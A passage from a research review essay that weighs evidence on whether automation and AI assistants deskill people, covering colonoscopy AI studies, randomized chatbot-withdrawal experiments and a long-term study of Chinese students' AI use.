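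Pilots seemed to do better on these cognitive tasks if they kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew it. This is some of the best evidence that judgment might fade sooner than technique. However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at one stage of their career and had no scores from before the pilots began using automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map display, which would be never-skilling rather than deskilling.

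Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to study how the amount of automation affects people. They ranked systems by how much of the work was automated, from gathering information, through analyzing it and choosing an action, to carrying the action out. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked. When the system failed, people who had used more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action.

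By that ranking, the line falls between an assistant that lists the evidence for and against a medical treatment and a riskier one that recommends the treatment. But these were mostly laboratory experiments on how well people recover from system failures during or soon after automated work. They didn't measure what people lose over years.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an accidental withdrawal test, which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team published as a case in 2018. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. When their company stopped using it, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

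The length of use makes this case valuable, since almost no experiment lasts ten years. The group's procedural knowledge of accounting faded, but a case study of one group can't show how much each person had known beforehand or how quickly they would have relearned it. Many people forget a procedure they have not used for ten years, whether a machine or a colleague did it in the meantime.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

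The best-known study of deskilling by AI looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is an unusually well-supported proxy, because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

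Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it in ordinary practice.

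The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All 1,443 were done without AI. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

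Before the introduction of AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterward, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The researchers also calculated an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of examinations where the doctor found one divided by the number where the doctor did not. These odds were 226/569 = 0.40 before and 145/503 = 0.29 after, a ratio of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. Adjusting for patients' age and sex, and for differences between doctors, lowered the ratio to 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

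Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The average for advanced adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, stayed at about 0.06. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These results give no sign that doctors overlooked more of the most dangerous growths, but a study of this size could easily fail to detect such a change.

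The drop also varied widely between centers. The figures for the period after AI was introduced are calculated from the totals Budzyń and colleagues report.

| Detection rate without AI | Before AI | After AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Center 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| Center 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Center 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centers with the highest rates at the start account for most of the drop. That might mean better doctors had more skill to lose. Regression to the mean could also explain it, because a center with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will probably have a more typical rate in the next, regardless of what software it installs. Budzyń and colleagues mention both possibilities.

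Finding an adenoma is a visual search task that takes expertise and patience, but it doesn't require the doctor to weigh conflicting evidence or decide whether a recommendation suits the patient.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

The trial assigned which days the software was used, but not which doctors were exposed to AI. All four centers got it at about the same time. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore explain the drop, and at least one other important thing did.

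On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. This freed capacity, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the centers introduced AI to 1,382 afterward, with and without AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have been more hurried or tired. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. If these replaced screening appointments, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study.

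The change in patients may be the bigger problem. Those examined after the introduction were slightly younger (a median age of 59 compared with 62), and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age into only two groups, split at 60, and they did not know why 37% of patients were examined. If patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors searched as well as before.

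In the same period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is lower than the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI, though the gap could be chance. If the software improves detection, as many randomized trials have found, the lower rate suggests that there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Deskilling could also explain it, if doctors had become less careful whether or not they were using the software, and the software made up for only part of the decline.

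The gap between days with AI (25.3%) and days without it (22.4%) is about 3 points. This gap estimates Trattner's Tool-Removal Cost, and the assignment by date supports the estimate, at least if the assignment covered every patient. The 6-point drop is the estimate of lost skill, but it is not backed by random assignment.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear whether the trial randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who inspect for longer tend to find more growths, so the researchers could have used these times to check whether doctors had begun to hurry or were overlooking growths at their usual pace.

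Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. An experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) provides some evidence for this, since doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI support. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen may search less actively even on days when no marker will appear. They would then have kept the ability but lost some of the readiness to use it, which has the same result for the patient, though a reminder might be enough to restore that readiness.

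### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied to the study in the same journal with a letter of the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, and proposed calling the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and attend to other parts, such as making sure the camera has seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

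In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result. They called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the closest thing to a replication so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, rather than an adenoma, so the measure did not require a laboratory result.

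| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Their rate afterward was 36.3%, but this is weak evidence of a lasting gain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the average depends mostly on the other four. After the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03, or practically no change. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93, also statistically indistinguishable from no change.

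This is good evidence against a large loss, but not against a moderate one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.76 would lower their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a fall of five points, which is close to the Polish result. The study also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. It averaged results over the whole last phase, so a temporary dip in the first weeks would be hard to see.

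Taking the AI away may also have had little effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors because it had not helped them in the first place. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. They found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software because its false alarms distracted them. Researchers learn nothing about dependence by taking away a tool that doctors ignore, so a study of deskilling has to record how much people relied on the tool, as well as whether they had it.

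A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one center for three years, from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when results are better than a target rate and falls when they are worse. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the center introduced the software.

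*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, called the Japanese results reassuring but warned that the team included developers of detection software. It also said that the Polish drop was worst among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because every doctor in that study was experienced. Like the Polish study, the Japanese one had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors who improved over three years might have improved more without it.

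In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and only 16 in those examined with it. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small, that the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across and would be hard to overlook, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching did not account for. On the cancers, the reply seems more plausible. But the criticism exposes a weakness in the detection rate, which counts a tiny harmless adenoma the same as a dangerous one. Software that finds many small growths can raise the rate without making the examination better at preventing cancer.

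The largest study had a comparison group, which the others lacked, but it did not test doctors after taking the AI away. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers US Veterans Health Administration hospitals, some of which were randomly selected to receive the software. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not.

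In the Polish paper, Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the unassisted group also used AI on other patients and might have become worse without it. Such a decline can't explain the American result, since the control sites had not received the devices, so at least some of the benefit is real. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' own skills remains undetermined.

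*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results together leave the question open. Using the software does not seem to generally cause a six-point drop within three months, but a smaller or slower loss would fit all three studies.

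### What carries over to chat assistants

Inserting failures also works well for studying AI assistants, with errors planted in the assistant's answers instead of gauge malfunctions. Competing tasks are already present, since most people consult an assistant in the middle of other work. A study that pays participants only to evaluate answers would resemble the second gauge experiment, in which almost everyone was vigilant, and would probably make users look more careful than they are.

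Planted errors should include omissions. If an assistant recommends a medicine but leaves out a dangerous interaction, the answer contains no false statement, so a user who checks each statement would find no mistake. A test that plants only false statements measures commission errors but misses omission errors, the other half of automation bias.

The errors also have to be rare, because people are more likely to miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) similarly found that people monitored simulated cockpit systems less well as the automation became more reliable. A better assistant may therefore make its users less likely to catch each remaining error, even as fewer errors get through overall. A fall in the detection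 rate after a new model comes out would not by itself mean that users' judgment had weakened.

This makes it hard to measure one person's detection rate. Suppose someone reads 200 answers a month and researchers plant an error in 1% of them, or two a month. To estimate the person's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, the researchers would need around 100 errors, which would take more than four years. Planting errors in a fifth of the answers would take less than three months, but the user would soon learn to expect them and check more. Researchers can keep errors rare and finish in a reasonable time only by pooling many users, which gives them a detection rate for the group but not for any one person.

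In the gauge task, anyone who looked could see that a pointer was outside its range, so a miss meant that the participant had not paid attention. But a user talking with an assistant can read a flawed argument with full attention and still miss the flaw, either because they no longer check arguments carefully or because they never knew enough to catch it. To tell these apart, researchers can remove the assistant, give the same person similar flawed arguments from another source, and clearly instruct them to look for mistakes. If the person finds these flaws but misses the ones in the assistant's answers, the problem is complacency. A person who misses both lacks the ability to find them, and only an earlier test could show whether they ever had it.

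## How do people perform once the assistant is taken away?

In a randomized withdrawal test, researchers randomly choose who practices with an assistant, then test everyone without it. Any difference between the groups is then due to the assistant or to chance, not to the kind of person who chooses to use one. Many of these experiments gave people an assistant for less than an hour, so they are only a proxy for the effects of months of use. Most of the experiments tested mathematics, coding or knowledge of a topic, though a few included tasks that come close to judgment.

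### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants practiced on 12 fraction problems, and the AI group could get any solution from GPT-5 by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the three final problems, compared with 74% for the control group.

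Part of that 17-point gap comes from how the researchers chose whose data to analyze. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The screening removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%), so the control group lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

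In the second experiment, everyone tried three easy problems alone before the practice began, and the researchers used those to screen participants instead. They excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups saw their screens change. The gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%. If the assistant had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about twice in a hundred experiments. The gap was about the same size (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The 6-point gap is a much better estimate than the 17 points from the first experiment.

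The final test had only three problems, and participants had already seen one of them, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, during practice. Those who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over those who had copied the answer, and that advantage may not extend to other fraction problems.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. In one pair, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow most commuters in its first year, and two economists argue that such studies stop too soon. The correct answer was that the economists would want to know whether the delays last. After five practice questions, participants answered three more without help. The AI group got 76% of these right and the control group 89%.

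These questions are the closest Liu and colleagues came to measuring judgment, because participants had to work out how evidence bears on a claim. But they only had to recognize the right reply in a list of four, and never had to decide whether the analyst or the economists were right.

### What a skipped problem measures

Liu and colleagues use skipped problems to measure persistence. Subtracting the percentages of problems solved and skipped from 100% gives the percentage that people attempted and got wrong.

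| Final problems without AI | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment, AI group | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First fraction experiment, control group | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second fraction experiment, AI group | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second fraction experiment, control group | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading experiment, AI group | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading experiment, control group | 89% | 1% | 10% |

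In all three experiments, skipped problems accounted for about half of the gap in solve rates. The difference in skipping was statistically clear in the first fraction experiment and the reading experiment, but not in the second fraction experiment, which had the most participants.

The reading experiment also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly. This rule is useful because people who have given up often click an answer at random.

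Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they could finish sooner by skipping problems without losing money. They might have skipped a problem because it was too hard, because they were tired, or because unaided work felt pointless after the assistant had given them a run of answers. Researchers could narrow down the reason by recording how long people try before they skip, and by using problems that an earlier test has shown they can solve.

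A person who gives up on weighing two conflicting reports usually still forms an opinion, perhaps from whichever one they read first, rather than skipping the question. A study of judgment would therefore have to record how much evidence people looked at before they decided.

### Asking for answers

After the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 189 people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

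This comparison was not randomized. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, which suggests that they began with similar skill. But another 37 people, who said they had not used the assistant at all, solved 89%, which was 12 percentage points more than the control group, who had also worked alone. The assistant can't explain that difference, since most of the 37 never sent it a message. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, and three easy problems were too crude a test to reveal it. If the strongest people tended to ignore the assistant, those who asked it for answers would have been weaker on average even before they used it.

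Liu and colleagues also report that people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones, while the control group scored 1 point higher. This drop may not be deskilling, because two of the three final problems had more steps than any of the easy ones, and people who had missed the practice could show the same drop without having lost any ability.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the students' assistants. According to PsyPost, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had "GPT Tutor", which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. A third group had no AI.

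During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On an exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had an assistant. Students who had used GPT Tutor did not score detectably lower.

These percentages are relative to the control group's grades, which makes them look larger than they would in points. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the results to standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. GPT Base students scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group on the exam, or about 5 points out of 100. GPT Tutor students scored 0.01 standard deviations below it, so they did no better than students who had practiced alone, even though their practice grades had more than doubled with GPT Tutor.

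Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly chose some learners and steered them toward using the same AI tool more actively. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, Franco and colleagues (2026) gave some students written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. Those students pasted fewer questions into it, but their exam scores did not rise. Steering people away from ready-made answers seems to help in many settings, but changing how they use an assistant does not guarantee that they learn more.

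The design of an assistant also made a difference in a decision-making task. Trattner describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people recommended exercises with help from an AI. People who saw contrastive explanations, which give reasons why one option is better than another, did better on their own immediately afterward than people who saw one-sided explanations. This compares two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show whether either group did better or worse than people who had no AI.

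### Learning a new tool or topic

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several processes at once. None had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding errors in it.

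The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either difference is large for such a short session, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The control group scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time before completing both programs, which everyone in the AI group completed.

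The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group ran into more errors while programming and learned from fixing them on their own. Finding errors is close to judgment because it requires noticing that something plausible is wrong. But the researchers had not planned this breakdown, and spotting a bug in Trio code may have little in common with spotting a weak argument. Since everyone was new to Trio, the result is about failing to learn a skill (never-skilling) rather than losing one (deskilling).

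In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched from their first recruitment platform to one where they could record participants' screens. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on asking people not to use outside help, so some of the scores they counted as unassisted may reflect such help.

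Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, ran all their tests within minutes of the practice. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, a randomized trial with 120 undergraduates, Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before giving a surprise test. Fan reports that students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A passing reaction to losing the chatbot can't explain a gap six weeks later. However, the trial measured how much students remembered of the material, not their judgment or general ability to learn. The 45 days were also a delay before the test, not a period of daily AI use.

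### Experiments that found a gain or no loss

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped. At Middlebury College in the United States, they gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the others could search the web but not use AI. Proctors watched both groups.

On a test without aids immediately afterward, the students without AI averaged 56.3%. Earlier access to AI raised scores by about 7 points (0.28 standard deviations). On a surprise test a week later, the gain was about 4 points (0.21 standard deviations). This later gain is less certain, because a gain that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

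Cheating may explain some of the first gain. Students allowed to use AI for the essay were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the test that followed. Excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any violations a week later.

The students also wrote a second essay a week later, without AI. One prompt asked which obstacle to carbon capture was most important to overcome first, and why. Human and AI graders scored students who had been allowed AI higher than those who had not, by 0.24 standard deviations overall and 0.35 for use of evidence. The overall difference could be due to chance, and use of evidence was only one of five qualities graded. Still, choosing an obstacle and defending the choice is closer to exercising judgment than answering multiple-choice questions is, and the scores show no sign that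 AI had made students worse at it.

How the students used AI may explain why these results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. Among the students who used the ChatGPT account provided, 61% used it only for help with their own work, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% (seven students) only had it do the work for them. Graders rated those seven students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were slightly worse than the control group's. This is weak evidence because there were only seven students and they chose their own approach, though the pattern resembles the one among people who asked for answers to fraction problems.

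Time also mattered, since nearly everyone worked for the full 35 minutes and students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many students would probably use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

They also pooled 14 other randomized trials in which students took a test without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). GPT Base had the largest loss. The pool covers only students, so it leaves out Liu and colleagues' online participants and Shen and Tamkin's programmers. It also doesn't include Barcaui's trial. Several trials tested AI that researchers had set up for teaching, which probably teaches better than an ordinary chatbot. The average may also be too high if researchers publish successes more often than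 failures. Fan cites a separate meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias.

Other experiments found no clear effect. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which researchers gave randomly chosen students earlier access to two AI tools. Those students scored higher on homework while they had the tools, but their scores on an exam without AI did not differ significantly from the other students' scores. Once everyone had access, students who sent more messages to the chatbot did worse on the next exam. Students who were less confident in their ability also used the tools more, so the heavy users may already have been struggling.

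Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people benefited from assistance while they had it. According to Trattner's summary, they detected neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning afterward. Null results like these can rule out only effects large enough for the study to detect.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) got a mixed result with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants had to arrange six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. They solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Each press lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money.

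In the last phase, the three groups were equally accurate but differed in speed, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed. People who had had the cheaper help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no help and 87 for those who had had the more expensive help. All three groups had become faster or more accurate since the start. The group with the cheaper help had improved least, although the statistical evidence for that comparison was weak.

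People who had asked for help also did worse in the last phase than people who had not. These groups were also self-selected, since 33 of the 82 people with access to the button never used it. In an analysis more useful for measurement, Wu and colleagues used each person's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance in the last. The predictions were too high for people who had used the button and slightly too low for those who had not.

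### From minutes to months

A lower score right after the assistant disappears can have several causes, and they lead to different predictions about months of use.

The simplest explanation is that people who let an assistant solve practice problems get less practice themselves. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice, so the control group may have been getting better while the AI group did not. If that is the whole explanation, the AI group has fallen behind people who practiced without losing any skill it already had. The gap should then persist after a delay, as it did in Barcaui's trial, and widen for as long as only one group practices. It should also be limited to the skills that the assistant took over. Beginners would be affected most, and experts only if their skills fade without use. Missed practice would also fit the finding by Strömberg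 and colleagues (2026) that exam losses among Chinese secondary students were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

Losing a tool in the middle of a task may also annoy people or throw them off. That reaction should pass within hours, and there is no reason to expect it to build up over months. The second fraction experiment tried to account for it with a sidebar of three worked examples that also disappeared, and a gap remained. But losing three worked examples is much less frustrating than losing a program that answers everything. Liu and colleagues did not test people again the next day in a session where nobody expected an assistant, which would have been a better check.

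People may also have made little effort because nothing depended on the result. The experiments differ in whether participants earned more for correct answers. In the table below, the scores for students with AI in the Middlebury experiment are the control group's average plus the estimated gain.

| Test without AI | Pay for correct answers | Delay | Practiced with AI | Practiced without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
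| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | No | None | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | No | None | 76% | 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin, coding quiz | No | Minutes | 50% | 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes, first test | Yes, lottery tickets | Minutes | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Contractor and Reyes, second test | Yes, lottery tickets | One week | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The AI groups did worse in the experiments that paid a flat fee and better in one that rewarded correct answers. Wu and colleagues also paid for correct answers and found no loss of accuracy. This suggests that low effort explains part of the losses, but the evidence is weak because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, most of the Middlebury students asked for explanations, while most of the people solving fractions asked for answers. Repeating the fraction experiment with pay for each correct answer would test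 this directly.

If the gap disappeared once people were paid, months of AI use may have left their abilities intact but made them less willing to use them when nothing obvious is at stake. That would still be a loss of independent judgment, which includes the willingness to use it, and hardly anyone is paid to check a news story or question medical advice.

Liu and colleagues propose two further explanations, both of which would make the effect grow with use. People used to getting answers in seconds may start to feel that working alone takes unreasonably long, so they turn to the assistant more often, which strengthens the feeling. People who seldom work alone may also never find out what they can do, which makes them quicker to give up. Both explanations are plausible, but a single-session experiment can't test whether either process builds up over time.

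Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions doesn't work either. If every 15-minute session lowered people's scores by 6 percentage points, as a literal reading of the second fraction experiment would imply, someone who started out solving 77% of the problems would solve none after 13 sessions. Much more likely, the effect wears off between sessions, levels off, or mostly reflects practice that other people got. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires studies that follow people for longer, such as the four-week dialogue study by Rani and colleagues that Trattner cites.

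## What do studies lasting months or years show?

Studies that follow people for weeks, months or years usually have less control over who uses AI than short experiments do. Researchers cannot easily keep a large group away from chatbots for years, so most long studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or compare results from before and after AI arrived. Nearly all of them measured performance in school subjects or work output, and only one, which lasted four weeks, tested something close to judgment.

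### Judging news over four weeks

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked American and British adults to decide whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. AI programs had produced the fake items, one of which reported violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage.

Participants completed three sessions, at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged those items again, and then judged four new items alone.

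Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy on the items they answered before talking to the chatbot that day was 6.8 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These two unassisted measures differ mainly in timing. In the later sessions, participants judged the opening items two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot and the closing items minutes after one. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue lowered the closing scores, and that people recovered between sessions. Fatigue would explain the lower scores only if it grew from one session to the next, because participants had also just finished a long conversation when they judged the closing items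 in week 0. It could have grown, since the later sessions were slightly longer and people doing the same task for the third time may have cared less.

The fall in the closing scores came almost entirely from the fake items. Accuracy on those dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least in the minutes after using the chatbot. If they had only become more willing to believe everything, they would also have judged more of the real items correctly.

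The results on the two measures may also differ less than they appear to. The 95% confidence interval for the opening items runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so it includes a fall as large as the one on the closing items. Each person judged only four items at a time, from a pool of 49. Rani and colleagues accounted for differences between people but do not describe adjusting for item difficulty. If the week 4 items happened to be harder, scores would have fallen without any change in the participants.

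The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate Trattner's Epistemic Transfer Effect, and people might get worse at the task from boredom alone. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

The opening items are the better test of lasting erosion, and their result is inconclusive. It makes a large improvement unlikely, even though the chatbot had explained the right answer to eight items by then. But participants spent at most two hours in the study over the month, so the study is weak evidence about people who consult an assistant every day. It also couldn't measure overreliance, because the researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong.

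### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied far more people for far longer in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. Their data cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) at nine schools in one county in central China. The students chose their own AI tools, most often the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, and used them as they liked. Almost none used generative AI when the records began in September 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025.

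The local education bureau supplied scores from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. Students collected and submitted homework through an online platform, which recorded the times. The study covers 30 months, but the bureau had records only from each student's current school, so only the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 had three years of data. Students in grades 7 and 10 had one year.

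Students started using AI in different months, which is called staggered adoption, and the researchers used this to estimate its effect. Take the students who started in October 2024. The first step is to calculate how much their average exam score changed between September, the month before they started, and some later month, such as March. The second is to calculate the change over the same months among students who had still never used AI by June 2025. The estimated effect is the difference:

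*effect of AI = change among new users − change among never-users over the same months*

Suppose the new users fell from 101 to 82, a change of −19, while the never-users rose from 100 to 101, a change of +1. The estimated effect would be −19 − 1 = −20. The researchers repeated this for every starting month and length of use, then averaged the results.

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups, such as family income, and anything that affects everyone in the same month, such as a hard exam. It can't remove the effect of anything else that began to affect only the new users around the time they started. The method therefore assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed in the same way. Before the new users started, the two groups' scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2%.

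In the table below, percentages are relative to the average among students who were not yet using AI.

| Outcome | Time since starting to use AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6 to 10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months | −19 minutes, from 64 |
| Monthly exam score | 6 to 10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam | Two years or more | −24% |
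| College entrance exam | Two years or more | −18% |

The loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then leveled off, while the loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size. Monthly exams test recent lessons, while entrance exams test several years of material. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the delay to this difference, because a recent AI user had learned much of the entrance exam material before starting to use AI.

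If that explanation is right, the students mostly kept what they already knew but did not learn the material that followed, which is never-skilling rather than deskilling. The study is strong evidence that heavy use can keep students from learning, but weak evidence that it takes away abilities they already have.

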